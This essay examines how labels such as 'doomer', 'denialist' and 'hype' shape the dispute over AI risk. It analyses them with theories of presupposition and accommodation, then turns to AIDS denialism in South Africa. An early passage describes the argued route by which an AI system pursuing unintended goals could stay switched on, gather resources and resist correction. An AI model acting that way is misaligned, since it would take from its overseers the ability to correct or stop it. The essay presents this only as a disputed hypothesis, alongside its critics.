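# How loaded labels such as "denialist", "doomer" and "hype-monger" shape disagreement about AI risk

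## The disagreement about AI risk and the names given to its sides

Artificial intelligence (AI) may do many kinds of harm, from unfair hiring decisions to human extinction, and people who know the technology well disagree about how much to expect. This disagreement exists within universities, companies and governments. People who fear that AI could kill everybody are called "doomers" by those who find the fear absurd, and they call people who dismiss it "deniers". Both words are loaded labels, which describe a person or a view while taking a judgement of it for granted. A speaker who calls somebody a denier, for example, treats the reality of the danger as settled without arguing for it.

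### Existential risk and p(doom)

The gravest harm in dispute is called existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally irreversible catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. Everyday usage is looser. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found writers on both sides switching between "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" without saying whether they meant the same thing, and proposed using "existential" mainly for extinction. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, note that researchers who work on bias and inequality sometimes call a risk existential because it threatens the existence of a particular person or community. Two people can therefore agree that AI poses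 an existential risk but mean quite different events.

Swoboda and colleagues describe two main ways AI might cause human extinction. The first is accident or misuse, such as a small group using an AI system to design a pathogen and work out how to make it. The second, which gets more attention in the literature, is a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The argument is that nobody knows how to specify exactly what people want, that staying switched on and gathering resources would help with almost any goal, and that a system far more capable than its makers could therefore resist correction. Critics dispute several of these steps. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told a newspaper in 2024 that the outcome was "very unlikely and speculative", and doubted that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

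A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing such a catastrophe. It is a statement of belief, since humanity has never gone extinct and there is no frequency to observe. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an article on AISafety.info, a website where specialists and volunteers explain AI risk, makes this point and adds that definitions of "doom" vary. It is also not obvious which numbers are high. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist when an interviewer asked for her p(doom), and then put it at about 15%. Bristow and colleagues report that people across the spectrum have criticised the term as subjective, alarmist and unscientific.

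### Five questions inside one dispute

The question "Is AI dangerous?" combines several questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Most of the argument is about five of them: what AI systems can do now, how fast they will improve, how likely a catastrophe is, which harms deserve attention first, and what governments and companies should do.

The linguist Emily Bender denies that even the question about present abilities has a single subject. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argued that the phrase "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that it lumps together programs that predict the shape of proteins, play chess or generate text. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a well-known critic of the industry, has a narrower complaint about large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots.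 Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reported that he said in December 2025 that these models were not delivering the promised revolution and probably never would, but that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do whatever humans can do, still might.

A view about how fast AI is progressing is easily mistaken for a view about how dangerous it is, as an episode from 2025 shows. OpenAI's model GPT-5, released that August, disappointed many people, and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports interviews with the people he meant. Most of them expected dangerous systems slightly later than before, but their view of the danger had hardly changed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case "isn't about imminence",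 and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, held that the problem would be urgent even if AGI were thirty years away.

The argument over which harms come first is partly about attention. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, regards talk of extinction as a diversion from harms that AI is already doing, and Nick Clegg, the politician turned Meta executive, has also said that current problems deserve full attention. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this as the "Distraction Argument" and tested its premises. They found no evidence that talk of extinction drives investment in AI, and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had caused both the investment and the worry. This weakens the argument, but attention may still be limited, and the present harms remain. *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) lists faked pornography, phishing, disinformation and surveillance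 among them.

Proposals for what to do range from removing obstacles to AI development to pausing it. In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Others want regulation without a pause, or want courts to make companies pay for the damage they cause. Some opponents of regulation propose such liability as a substitute for it. Marcus (2026) rejects this in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, arguing that liability does little without suitable rules.

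### Why the answers do not form two camps

Marcus's answers cut across the usual division. He thinks present systems are overrated, and in June 2023 he also thought the threat of human extinction was overblown, according to The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023). Yet he wants strict regulation. In September 2026 he argued on American television that companies could not be left to police themselves (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026), and within a week he gave the warning reported in Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026). These positions are consistent. At a talk summarised in Zuckerman's *Govern or be governed* (2025), Marcus complained that societies were organising themselves around an experimental technology that copes terribly with novel situations. If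 he is right, the weakness of the systems is itself a source of danger.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen holds nearly the reverse. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the dispute by the news agency AFP, published by eNCA, puts him among those who see the technology's advance as inevitable and fundamentally good, and who oppose regulation. Andreessen has written that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, agrees with Andreessen that the technology will be enormously powerful, but warns that it could wipe out humanity. His critics call him a hypocrite for continuing to build it. His company says that all AI firms, itself included, need more scrutiny, and Amodei agrees with Marcus that outsiders should have a say in the technology.

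Attempts to divide this disagreement into two sides tend to merge the question of how capable AI is with the question of how dangerous it is. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided critics of AI into those who think it "real and dangerous" and those who think it "fake and it sucks", and blamed Marcus for inspiring the second group. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, objected that Newton had misdescribed both the people and their ideas. Newton's division leaves no room for someone who thinks AI is both overrated and dangerous.

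The two-camp picture does have some basis. Bristow and colleagues examined its best-known version, "AI ethics" (concerned with bias, labour and inequality) against "AI safety" (concerned with loss of control), and concluded that the groups do differ over how likely AI is to escape control. That difference leads to others, including how to spend money and whether the other side is acting in good faith. But both groups distrust AI companies and support many of the same policies. Some people belong to neither group and care mainly about national security or profit, and *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) also describes them. By 2026 there were also people who saw AI chiefly as a way for corporate elites to gather power, whom the guest in an interview by Qureshi (2026) called "AI populists".

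### The labels in circulation

Most of the labels below have an ordinary meaning outside the AI dispute and have kept some of its flavour.

| Label | Meaning | Who usually applies it, and to whom | Self-label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denialist, denier | Someone who refuses to accept an established fact | People alarmed or impressed by AI, to those who dismiss its dangers or its abilities | No known group |
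| Sceptic | Someone who doubts large claims about AI | Journalists and opponents, to critics of the industry or of extinction warnings | Yes, commonly |
| Doomer | Someone who thinks AI may well cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe | Opponents of regulation, to safety researchers and some company heads; journalists, as shorthand | Seldom; most prefer to speak of "AI safety" |
| Alarmist | Someone who spreads more fear than the facts warrant | Doubters, to anyone who issues a dire warning | No known group |
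| Booster | Someone who promotes AI and plays down its drawbacks | Critics and journalists, to investors and executives | Seldom |
| Hype-monger | Someone who spreads exaggerated claims, often for gain | Critics of the industry, to companies and their admirers, and sometimes to doomers | No known group |
| Accelerationist | Someone who wants AI to advance faster | Journalists and opponents, to investors and their political allies | Yes, often as "e/acc", for "effective accelerationist" |
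| Luddite | Someone hostile to new technology, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s | Promoters of AI, to people who resist its use | Sometimes, by critics who admire those workers |

"Doomer" covers the widest range of opinion. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three views that can get a person called a doomer: that extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it, that it is highly probable, and that it is inevitable. Many researchers and several heads of AI companies hold the first view, and hardly anyone holds the last. The explainer also reports Rob Bensinger's proposal to replace the word with bands of p(doom), so that "AGI-wary" would mean roughly 2 to 20% and "AGI-grim" more than 80%, with separate terms for what a person wants done. Khan's 15% would make her "AGI-wary", though she calls herself an optimist and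 a hostile speaker could call her a doomer. None of the proposed replacements has caught on.

Opponents also use "doomer" to portray a belief as an organised interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI.

The labels "denier" and "sceptic" are ambiguous because they don't specify what the person denies or doubts. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) uses "denier" for people who dismiss the danger. Other writers use it for people who dismiss the technology's abilities, and Marcus could be called a denier in the second sense but not the first. "Sceptic" has the same two uses, and translation adds a third. When Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) appeared in several languages, the German edition kept "Doomer", the French edition filed the article under "alarmistes", and the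 Portuguese edition filed it under "céticos", which means sceptics. Marcus prefers "realist", according to the podcast Keen On America, which calls him a "controversial AI sceptic" in the next sentence.

The same text can be accused of both hype and alarmism, even though one charge concerns exaggerated promises and the other exaggerated threats. In February 2026 Marcus accused Matt Shumer of ignoring the limits of current models in a widely read essay and of "trying to cause an alarm". The headline, *Gary Marcus calls out viral AI essay as alarmist 'hype'* (2026), combined the two complaints. A blogger who reposted the story cited a report that Spotify's best developers had not written a line of code since December as proof that Shumer was right. Whether the essay was hype depended on what the systems could do, which the label did not establish. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) uses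 the word openly to oppose the industry. He sets aside whether the industry's claims are accurate, objects to the power that they help it to gather, and recommends "undermining hypers' legitimacy".

Names that people choose for themselves can be loaded too. Bristow and colleagues point out that using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that a biased policing system threatens no one's safety. "Near term" can make people who work on present harms sound short-sighted, and "long term" flatters those who adopt it.

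### What a label might do to a disagreement

Apart from whether labels such as "denialist" and "doomer" are accurate, does applying them to opponents change what experts or audiences believe, and if so, in which direction?

A label might harden the disagreement. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the word turns a conclusion, which a person could revise on new evidence, into an identity, which is harder to give up, and that it then invites everyone else to pick a tribe. The post offers reasons but no measurements. Bristow and colleagues make a similar argument about sorting people into two groups, drawing on research into political conflict rather than the disagreement over AI. A label might also help. If it correctly signals to outsiders that a view has little evidence behind it, it could keep them from treating a settled question as an open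 one. Or it might do very little, because the people who repeat it already agree with one another and the people it describes have stopped listening. The effect may well differ between an expert, who has other evidence, and a newspaper reader, who may have little besides the label.

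## How a label carries a claim that nobody has argued for

A loaded label such as "AI risk denier" both describes a person and judges them, but a writer who uses it offers only the description for discussion. Philosophers and linguists have studied such labels for two centuries, and their work helps to explain how a reader can miss the judgment and which replies can challenge it.

### Bentham and Stevenson on words that judge

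Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, gave an early account of how labels can beg the question, or assume the very point in dispute, in *The Book of Fallacies* (1824). His example of begging the question was a person who says opium causes sleep because it is "soporiferous", which only means sleep-inducing. Aristotle had already listed this fallacy, but Bentham thought he had missed its most effective form, which needs just one word. Bentham called such words "question-begging appellatives".

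He sorted names into three kinds by the feeling attached to them: neutral ("desire", "habit"), eulogistic, which add approval ("industry", "generosity"), and dyslogistic, which add disapproval ("lust", "avarice"). He wrote that a speaker who uses a dyslogistic name "slips in another proposition" alongside the stated one: that the person or thing deserves disapproval. This second proposition usually needs proof, and the speaker gives none.

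One of Bentham's examples was "innovation". In his day the word meant something new and bad, while "improvement" meant something new and good. An opponent of reform would contradict himself if he condemned a measure while calling it an improvement. He could safely call it an innovation, though, because the measure really was new and nobody could show at once that the word was wrong. Bentham thought this gave the speaker's own partisans a pretext for a condemnation they already wanted to pass, and did not expect it to persuade the reformer. If "doomer" and "denialist" work the same way, their main audience is people who already agree with the speaker.

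Bentham considered a judging word fallacious only when its hidden proposition "is not true, and cannot be proved". He was less careful in his own writing. He wrote that when politicians said the time for a reform had not yet come, their objection "exists in the will, not in the judgment", which attributes a motive to them without any evidence about them.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described a related device in *Persuasive Definitions* (1938). He distinguished what a word describes from its emotive meaning, its power to express and arouse feelings. A persuasive definition changes what the word describes but keeps its emotive meaning. For example, someone who values imagination above learning may say that "true" culture is imaginative sensitivity, so that listeners who respect cultured people will transfer that respect to imaginative ones.

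People who use the AI labels often keep a word's force while changing what it describes, without offering a definition. "Denier" gets much of its force from its use for people who deny the Holocaust. A writer who calls someone a denier merely for finding AI forecasts too confident still draws on that association. People stretch "doomer" just as easily to cover different views.

### Presupposition and the common ground

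Stevenson's theory explains why such words stir people, but explaining why denying them so often fails requires the idea of presupposition. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted and does not assert. The usual example is "The king of France is bald", which presupposes that France has a king. Macagno (2023), in *Presuppositional Fallacies*, describes how philosophers have disagreed about such sentences. Bertrand Russell considered the sentence false because France has no king. Peter Strawson thought that the question of its truth did not arise, and that the right response was to point out that France has no king.

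Robert Stalnaker, another American philosopher, shifted attention from sentences to the people who use them. In his theory, as Kissine and Pantazi (2021) summarise it in *Pragmatic Accommodation*, people in a conversation share a common ground, which is the set of propositions they accept for the purposes of that conversation. Each proposition rules out some ways the world might be, and a speaker who asserts something proposes to rule out more. The content the speaker puts forward for discussion is called at-issue content. A presupposition is something that should already be in the common ground.

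Let *C* be the set of possibilities that are still open. If listeners accept the assertion that *p*, they keep only the possibilities in which *p* is true, so *C* becomes *C* ∩ *p*. A sentence that presupposes *q* is appropriate only if *q* is true in every possibility in *C* (*C* ⊆ *q*).

Suppose the people in a conversation haven't settled whether the danger from AI is an established fact, or whether Ana, an imaginary researcher, dismisses it. Then somebody calls Ana an AI denialist. The label presupposes that the danger is established, and if the listeners accept this, they settle the first question without hearing an argument. Even if they then decide that Ana is not a denialist, the conversation continues as though somebody had shown that AI is dangerous.

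In Stalnaker's account, listeners need only accept this for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not they believe it, as someone might accept a friend's version of a quarrel to hear the rest of the story.

### Accommodation

Speakers constantly presuppose things their listeners had not accepted. In one of Kissine and Pantazi's examples, a colleague arrives late for a meeting and says her car would not start. Nobody in the room knew she had a car, and nobody objects. The philosopher David Lewis called this silent acceptance "accommodation". Under his rule (Lewis 1979), if somebody says something that requires a presupposition that is not yet in place, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, other things being equal and within certain limits. Langton (2015), in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, illustrates the rule with the remark "Even George could win". Unless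 somebody asks what the speaker means by "even", the conversation goes on as if George were a weak candidate.

There are several explanations of why people accept a presupposed claim. Lombardi Vallauri (2016), in *The "exaptation" of linguistic implicit strategies*, argues that an assertion puts listeners on guard because it reveals that the speaker wants to change their minds. A speaker who presupposes the claim hides that aim by treating listeners as if they already know it. He also cites the Italian philosopher Marina Sbisà, who pointed out that rejecting a remark as out of order challenges the speaker's standing to make it, and most people would rather keep the conversation going. Macagno adds the French linguist Oswald Ducrot's idea that a presupposition sounds like the voice of the general public, so a listener who objects seems to be contradicting everybody.

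Lewis's rule also has limits. If the colleague who arrived late had blamed a camel that would not wake up, her listeners would hardly have accepted that she kept one. Macagno notes that accommodation also requires that the new proposition not conflict with what the listener already believes. An engineer who has concluded that AI is harmless will therefore notice and resist the claim that "denialist" presupposes. A reader with no view on the matter has less reason to resist it, especially when the label appears in a newspaper they trust.

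Accommodation can extend beyond trivial matters such as the ownership of a car. Kissine and Pantazi discuss the example of a school that tells parents: "We regret that children cannot accompany their parents to the commencement exercises." The ban is the main news in this sentence, and parents might well object to it, yet the school presents it as something they already know. Kissine and Pantazi also cite experiments in which people tacitly accepted false presuppositions. Somebody who has never heard that AI might be dangerous may likewise learn from a headline about "AI risk deniers" that the question is supposedly closed.

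Macagno shows how much a writer can take for granted by using one label. The Italian politician Matteo Salvini wrote that a plan to remove squatters in Rome was going ahead despite the "anti-community centers" who prefer drug dealers to policemen. The label twists the Italian name for community centres, many of which occupy buildings illegally. Salvini openly claimed only that the plan was going ahead. His readers probably already accepted that there were squatters and a plan to remove them. But he also took it for granted that the centres were against society and preferred drug dealers to the police. A reply that the plan had stalled would have left both of these claims unchallenged.

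### What "denialist", "doomer" and "hype" take for granted

The same kind of analysis works for the AI labels.

| Label | What it describes | What it takes for granted about the facts | What it suggests about motive or temperament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denialist | Somebody who rejects a claim about AI's dangers or abilities | The claim is an established fact | The person refuses to face the evidence, out of fear, pride or self-interest |
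| Doomer | Somebody who thinks AI may well cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe | In hostile use, the danger is small or imaginary | The person is gloomy by nature, or has joined something like a sect |
| Hype | A strong claim about what a technology can do | In "the AI hype", that people are exaggerating; in "That is hype", very little | Somebody profits from the exaggeration, or enthusiasm has carried somebody away |

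Linguists test whether a sentence presupposes something by negating the sentence, turning it into a question, and putting it after "if". These changes remove the speaker's commitment to the at-issue content, but usually not to the presuppositions. A speaker who asks whether the king of France is bald has not said that he is, but still takes it for granted that France has a king. When a presupposition persists in this way, linguists say that it "projects".

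Someone who asks "Is she an AI denialist?" is asking about her opinions and takes it as known that AI is dangerous. Someone who says "She is not an AI denialist" or "If she is an AI denialist, the committee should not appoint her" also takes this as known, so the claim that AI is dangerous passes all three tests. The claim comes from the noun "denialist", since the verb "deny" is neutral. A minister who denies taking a bribe may be telling the truth, and a journalist can report, without taking sides, that a researcher denies that AI is dangerous.

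The result for motive is less clear. One can say, "She is not an AI denialist; she read the evidence and it did not convince her." The speaker is rejecting only the suggestion that she was unwilling to look, so the motive seems to be part of what a speaker asserts by calling someone a denialist, rather than something the speaker takes for granted.

An opponent of regulation who says "He is not a doomer" may mean it as a compliment, because it clears the person of a belief that the speaker thinks is foolish. The speaker still assumes that the belief is foolish, and does so too when asking "Is he a doomer?" or saying "If he is a doomer, ignore his forecast." A journalist who uses "doomer" as shorthand may not assume this in any of these sentences. "He is a doomer, and he is right" sounds natural, whereas "She is a denialist, and she is right" comes close to contradicting itself, which suggests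 that "denialist" is tied more firmly to the claim that the person is wrong.

"That is hype" fails all three tests, since "That is not hype" denies the exaggeration, and "Is that hype?" and "If that is hype, investors will lose money" leave open whether anyone is exaggerating. The exaggeration is at-issue content, which means that the speaker is openly accusing someone of it and a listener can simply deny it. But a speaker who asks "When will the AI hype end?" or says "The AI hype has not ended" takes it for granted that people are exaggerating. Lombardi Vallauri gives a similar example, "Sue won't forgive his cheating", in which "his cheating" presents an accusation as something the listener already knows.

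The linguist Kai von Fintel proposed a fourth test in 2004. A listener can naturally say "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that" about something the speaker presupposed, but not about something the speaker asserted. Kissine and Pantazi give the example of a daughter who tells her father that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle next week. The father can say, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that you had a fiancé." It would be strange for him to say, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that you were moving to Seattle," because that was what she was telling him.

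A listener who is asked "Is she an AI denialist?" can naturally reply, "Wait a minute, I didn't know that anybody had established the danger." It would be odd to reply, "Wait a minute, I didn't know that she dismissed it", because the question is whether she does. A listener who disagrees with "That is hype" would simply say that it is not. The result for "He is not a doomer" is again unclear, because "Wait a minute, I didn't know that the danger was imaginary" makes sense after a sneer but is baffling after a neutral remark. Many listeners would be more likely to ask, "What do you mean, 'doomer'?", but people can object to any rude word this way, so that reply does not prove that "doomer" carries a presupposition.

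Denying a label can also mislead, because a denial normally leaves the label's presupposition in place unless the speaker adds something to reject it. "John doesn't regret having failed" normally presupposes that he failed. In Macagno's example, "John doesn't regret having failed, because in fact he passed," the added clause shows that the speaker rejects the whole description. A speaker can do the same with a label by saying "She is not a denialist, because nobody has established the danger." A speaker can also use the label but suspend its presupposition, as in "She is a denialist, if there is anything to deny."

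### Is the judgement presupposed, implied or expressed?

Philosophers who study slurs and evaluative words disagree about where the judgement in them comes from. In *Hybrid Evaluatives* (2016), Bianca Cepollaro and Isidora Stojanovic argued that it is a presupposition. On their account, someone who calls a show "lewd" describes it as sexually explicit and takes for granted that being explicit in that way makes something bad. This explains why somebody who sees nothing wrong with explicit shows will not want to say even that a show is *not* lewd. They treat slurs the same way, as describing a person as a member of a group and presupposing something bad about its members.

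Pekka Väyrynen argued instead, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), that the judgement is not part of the meaning of words such as "lewd". Listeners usually infer it because people who use these words usually disapprove of what they describe. Philosophers have developed a third view, mostly for slurs, in which a speaker uses the word to express contempt, much as one uses a swear word, and presupposes nothing by it.

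The tests with denial, questions and "if" cannot show which of these views is right, because other kinds of content survive them too. Suppose somebody denies that Rousseau helped write the *Principia Mathematica*, and mentions in passing that he was a French philosopher. The remark about his nationality survives the denial, as Kissine and Pantazi point out, but it is a side comment that the listener need not have known before.

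A more useful test is to state the presupposition as a condition, which usually means the speaker is no longer committed to it. "If France has a king, the king of France is bald" does not commit the speaker to there being a French king. Likewise, "If the danger is an established fact, then she is a denialist" does not commit the speaker to the danger being established. But "If the fears are groundless, then he is a doomer" still sounds scornful to many people, and a slur offends whatever condition comes before it. "Denialist" therefore fits the presupposition view well, at least for its claim about the facts. "Doomer" seems to be a mixture. Its scorn is closer to tone of voice, and listeners infer the claim that the danger is imaginary from knowing who usually talks this way.

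How someone can answer a loaded label depends on whether it presupposes a claim, invites an inference or only expresses scorn. A presupposition can be true or false, so people can argue about it. A speaker can withdraw an inference by adding, "I don't mean that unkindly." If the speaker has only expressed scorn, the listener has no claim to refute and can only object to the tone.

The study of slurs helps explain how words like "doomer" and "denialist" work, but the comparison doesn't imply that they do as much harm. Slurs typically target people for what they are, such as their race, and have helped to oppress those groups. The AI labels are aimed at people's opinions, and some of those people run large companies.

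### Why "I am not a denialist" leaves the claim standing

Someone can reject the label "denialist" either because they accept the established fact or because they think no such fact has been established. Saying only "I am not a denialist" normally suggests the first reason, because it leaves in place the label's assumption that there is an established fact. So a researcher who thinks the case for AI risk is weak, and who rejects the label in these words, sounds as if they agree that the danger is established. If they then explain their doubts, the explanation sounds like proof of denialism.

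Caponetto and Cepollaro (2023), in *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, describe the same trap with a different kind of hidden content. A man sees a woman in a large car and remarks that her husband will no doubt park it for her. His friend replies, "I don't think so." The reply contradicts the remark but doesn't challenge the idea that women are worse drivers, so the friend could continue, "She is an excellent driver for being a woman!"

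A label can also carry an unargued claim when someone uses it to defend a person. A supporter may tell a hostile audience that a safety researcher "is not a doomer" to make the researcher sound reasonable. The audience may come to think better of the researcher, but the remark may also confirm its poor opinion of everybody who expects a catastrophe.

Macagno reports Ducrot's view that somebody who wants to reject a presupposition has to leave the original question and start a new conversation about whether the presupposition was acceptable. Macagno adds that the burden of proof may shift in the process. The speaker who said "denialist" gave no argument, but the person who objects may have to justify rejecting what everybody supposedly accepts.

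### Blocking and what it costs

The philosopher Rae Langton used the term "blocking" for a reply that stops a presupposition from being accepted unnoticed. In its standard form, the listener first makes the hidden claim explicit, which Sbisà called "explicitation", and then contests it. Asked whether Ana is an AI denialist, a listener might say, "Are you assuming that the danger is an established fact? I don't think it is." A listener can respond to "doomer" in the same way, by asking, "Are you taking it for granted that there is no danger?" If the question is "When will the AI hype end?", the listener can ask which claims are exaggerated.

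Caponetto and Cepollaro note that the second step is optional. Asking "What are you implying?" may be enough, because the speaker must then defend the claim openly or drop it. Blocking succeeds if the claim does not enter the conversation unnoticed, even if the speaker then convinces everyone with good evidence. It can therefore force speakers on either side to give their reasons, whether they have evidence of AI's dangers or find such fears ridiculous.

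Blocking also has drawbacks, which Caponetto and Cepollaro (2022) describe in *Bending as Counterspeech*. It is confrontational, and it threatens the reputation of someone who has not openly said anything objectionable. This is risky for a person who depends on the speaker, as a junior researcher may depend on the head of a laboratory. The person who blocks must also be ready to give reasons, even though the speaker used only one word. The conversation then turns to the hidden claim, and the original topic has to wait.

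Caponetto and Cepollaro consider this change of topic a serious drawback because they are writing about bigotry, where the hidden claim is often one that people refuted long ago and should not have to refute again. In the dispute over AI, the change may be an advantage. If it is still an open question how dangerous AI is, discussing it is better than using a label that assumes an answer. People who think the question is closed will disagree, and will see the demand for evidence as a way of wasting their time. How serious the drawback of blocking is therefore depends partly on the claim that the label presupposes.

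Repeating a claim to reject it may also make it more familiar, and people tend to believe familiar claims. How often this happens is uncertain. Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023), in *Counterspeech*, mention evidence that people have exaggerated the danger, but that evidence comes from experiments on correcting false information, which is not quite the same as contesting a label.

A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to be present to block a presupposition. Langton (2022), in the announcement of the *Wedberg Lectures 2022*, stresses that presuppositions take hold through listeners' silence. A listener at a meeting can object immediately, but a reader who publishes an objection to a headline the next day will miss many of the people who saw it. Lombardi Vallauri likewise argues that presuppositions are harder to challenge in public messages than in private talk.

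One gentler reply, which Caponetto and Cepollaro call "bending", is to act as if the speaker had said something less objectionable. If someone asks whether Ana is a denialist, a colleague might answer, "Yes, she has doubts about the forecasts, and her article explains them well." If the speaker goes along with this, the conversation turns to Ana's reasons and nobody is embarrassed. But the colleague has twisted the speaker's words, which is also unfair, and has avoided the question of whether the danger is established. Silence can also express disapproval, mainly when the speaker expected an answer, but others may easily mistake it for agreement.

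### Does every word take something for granted?

One might object that these labels are not special, because all speech relies on presuppositions. Nobody could talk if they first had to assert everything they presuppose. In Lombardi Vallauri's example, before saying "My father has finished his book on the battle of Waterloo", a speaker would have to assert that he himself exists, that he has a father, that there is a place called Waterloo, and that a battle took place there. Even "artificial intelligence" carries a presupposition, if Bender is right that the term does not name a coherent set of technologies.

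The objection is correct, and it shows that presupposing something is not in itself a fault. It becomes a fault when a speaker presupposes the point in dispute. Macagno's test is whether the speaker has good reason to think the listener accepts the presupposed claim. Two people who both regard the danger from AI as established can call a third person a denialist without assuming anything either of them doubts. If one of them uses the word in a debate with somebody who thinks the danger is imaginary, they assume what the debate is supposed to decide. How loaded a label is can therefore depend on the listener.

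A label can be fair even if the person it describes rejects the claim it presupposes. Otherwise anybody could escape an accurate label by disagreeing with it. "Holocaust denier" is a fair description because the evidence for the Holocaust is overwhelming, and people who had no prior view can examine it. A label's fairness depends on whether somebody has made the case for the presupposed claim in a form that an informed person who has not taken sides can check.

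An unflattering word can easily meet this standard, so it would be a mistake to call a word loaded merely because it hurts. "Plagiarist" is a harsh name, but a critic can support it by laying two texts side by side. The accusation is also explicit, so a writer who says "I am not a plagiarist" denies all of it. "That is hype" is unflattering too, but readers can check whether the critic is right by comparing the disputed claim with what the system does.

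A label can be both loaded and accurate. If the danger from AI is established, some people who dismiss it may well be denialists. But calling an opponent who disputes the danger a denialist assumes that it is real without showing it, and may lead listeners to think that someone has shown it. The speaker can repair this by stating the claim separately and giving the evidence. Anybody with a computer can check whether AI programs write working software, and a person who still denies that they do is denying something plain. Whether AI will cause human extinction can't be checked in the same way, so a speaker who calls somebody a denialist about that needs some other way to show that the matter is settled. The usual scholarly definition of denialism requires a scientific consensus.

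## "Denialist" in the disputes over AIDS and tobacco, 1980s to 2010

Psychologists use "denial" for coping with a painful fact, such as a fatal diagnosis, by refusing to acknowledge it. "Holocaust denial" is the public claim that the Nazis did not murder millions of Jews. Its proponents usually call themselves "revisionists", which makes them sound like ordinary historians. "Denialism" recalls both uses. Eurozine's *Unreasonable doubt* calls the word's origins "obscure". In *Denialism*, an essay for The Guardian, Kahn-Harris describes denialism as everyday denial intensified into a whole way of seeing the world. By the 2000s, doctors and scientists were applying the word to people who rejected established findings about health, including the finding that HIV causes AIDS.

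### From AIDS "dissidents" to AIDS "denialists"

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, started the dispute in 1987 with an article suggesting that HIV did not cause AIDS. He was an expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, but he had never done research on HIV. *HIV Denial in the Internet Era* (Smith and Novella, 2007) traces later versions of the argument to his publications. Duesberg blamed "poppers", a recreational drug, for AIDS among gay men. Others blamed malnutrition and poor sanitation for AIDS in Africa, and eventually some blamed the AIDS medicines.

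It was reasonable at first to ask what caused AIDS. Even Kalichman (2015), a psychologist who has written a book against the movement, accepts this in *Commentary on "Questioning the HIV–AIDS Hypothesis"*, but he says that researchers had the answer within a few years. Dissenters had also argued that AIDS drugs were toxic and did little to prolong life. This claim was tested in the 1990s, when doctors began to combine newer drugs that attack the virus and far more patients survived. According to Smith and Novella, the dissenters then stopped accepting survival as evidence.

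The two sides also disagreed about what to call the dissenters. Wilson (2009), in *Is it wrong to call AIDS denialists "AIDS denialists"?*, reports that the dissenters preferred "sceptics", "rethinkers" or "dissidents", and that some thought "AIDS denialism" as offensive as a racial slur. But "dissident" is loaded too, because it usually describes someone who bravely opposes an oppressive government. Using it here presupposes that scientific institutions are suppressing the truth. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, went further and said that in an earlier age such people would have been "heretics that would be burnt at the stake". Kalichman answers that the dissenters are denialists, whatever they call themselves, because they use particular tactics to evade the facts.

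Mbeki made the dispute a matter of government policy. In 1999, under pressure to supply the drug zidovudine (AZT) to patients and pregnant women, he announced that it was dangerous and that the state would not provide it. He then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, which cast doubt on every drug that worked against the virus. In 2000 he convened a panel on the question, and Duesberg was one of its most prominent members. Mbeki also regarded the drugs as a Western effort to weaken his country, according to the Harvard School of Public Health. His health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, promoted garlic, beetroot and lemon juice.

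### Counting the deaths in South Africa

Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, estimated how many lives were lost because of this policy between 2000 and 2005. For each year, they took the number of people who died of AIDS (*D*), the share of patients the government could feasibly have treated (*f*) and the share who got treatment (*a*). They calculated the lives lost that year as *D* × (*f* − *a*).

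| Year | AIDS deaths | Actual coverage | Feasible coverage | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | under 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | under 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | under 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | under 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |
| Total | | | | 334,300 |

A life "lost" here means a death that treatment would have postponed, by 6.7 years on average, for a total of about 2.2 million years of life lost. By a similar calculation, nevirapine, a drug that reduces transmission from mother to baby, could have prevented about 35,000 infections among newborns.

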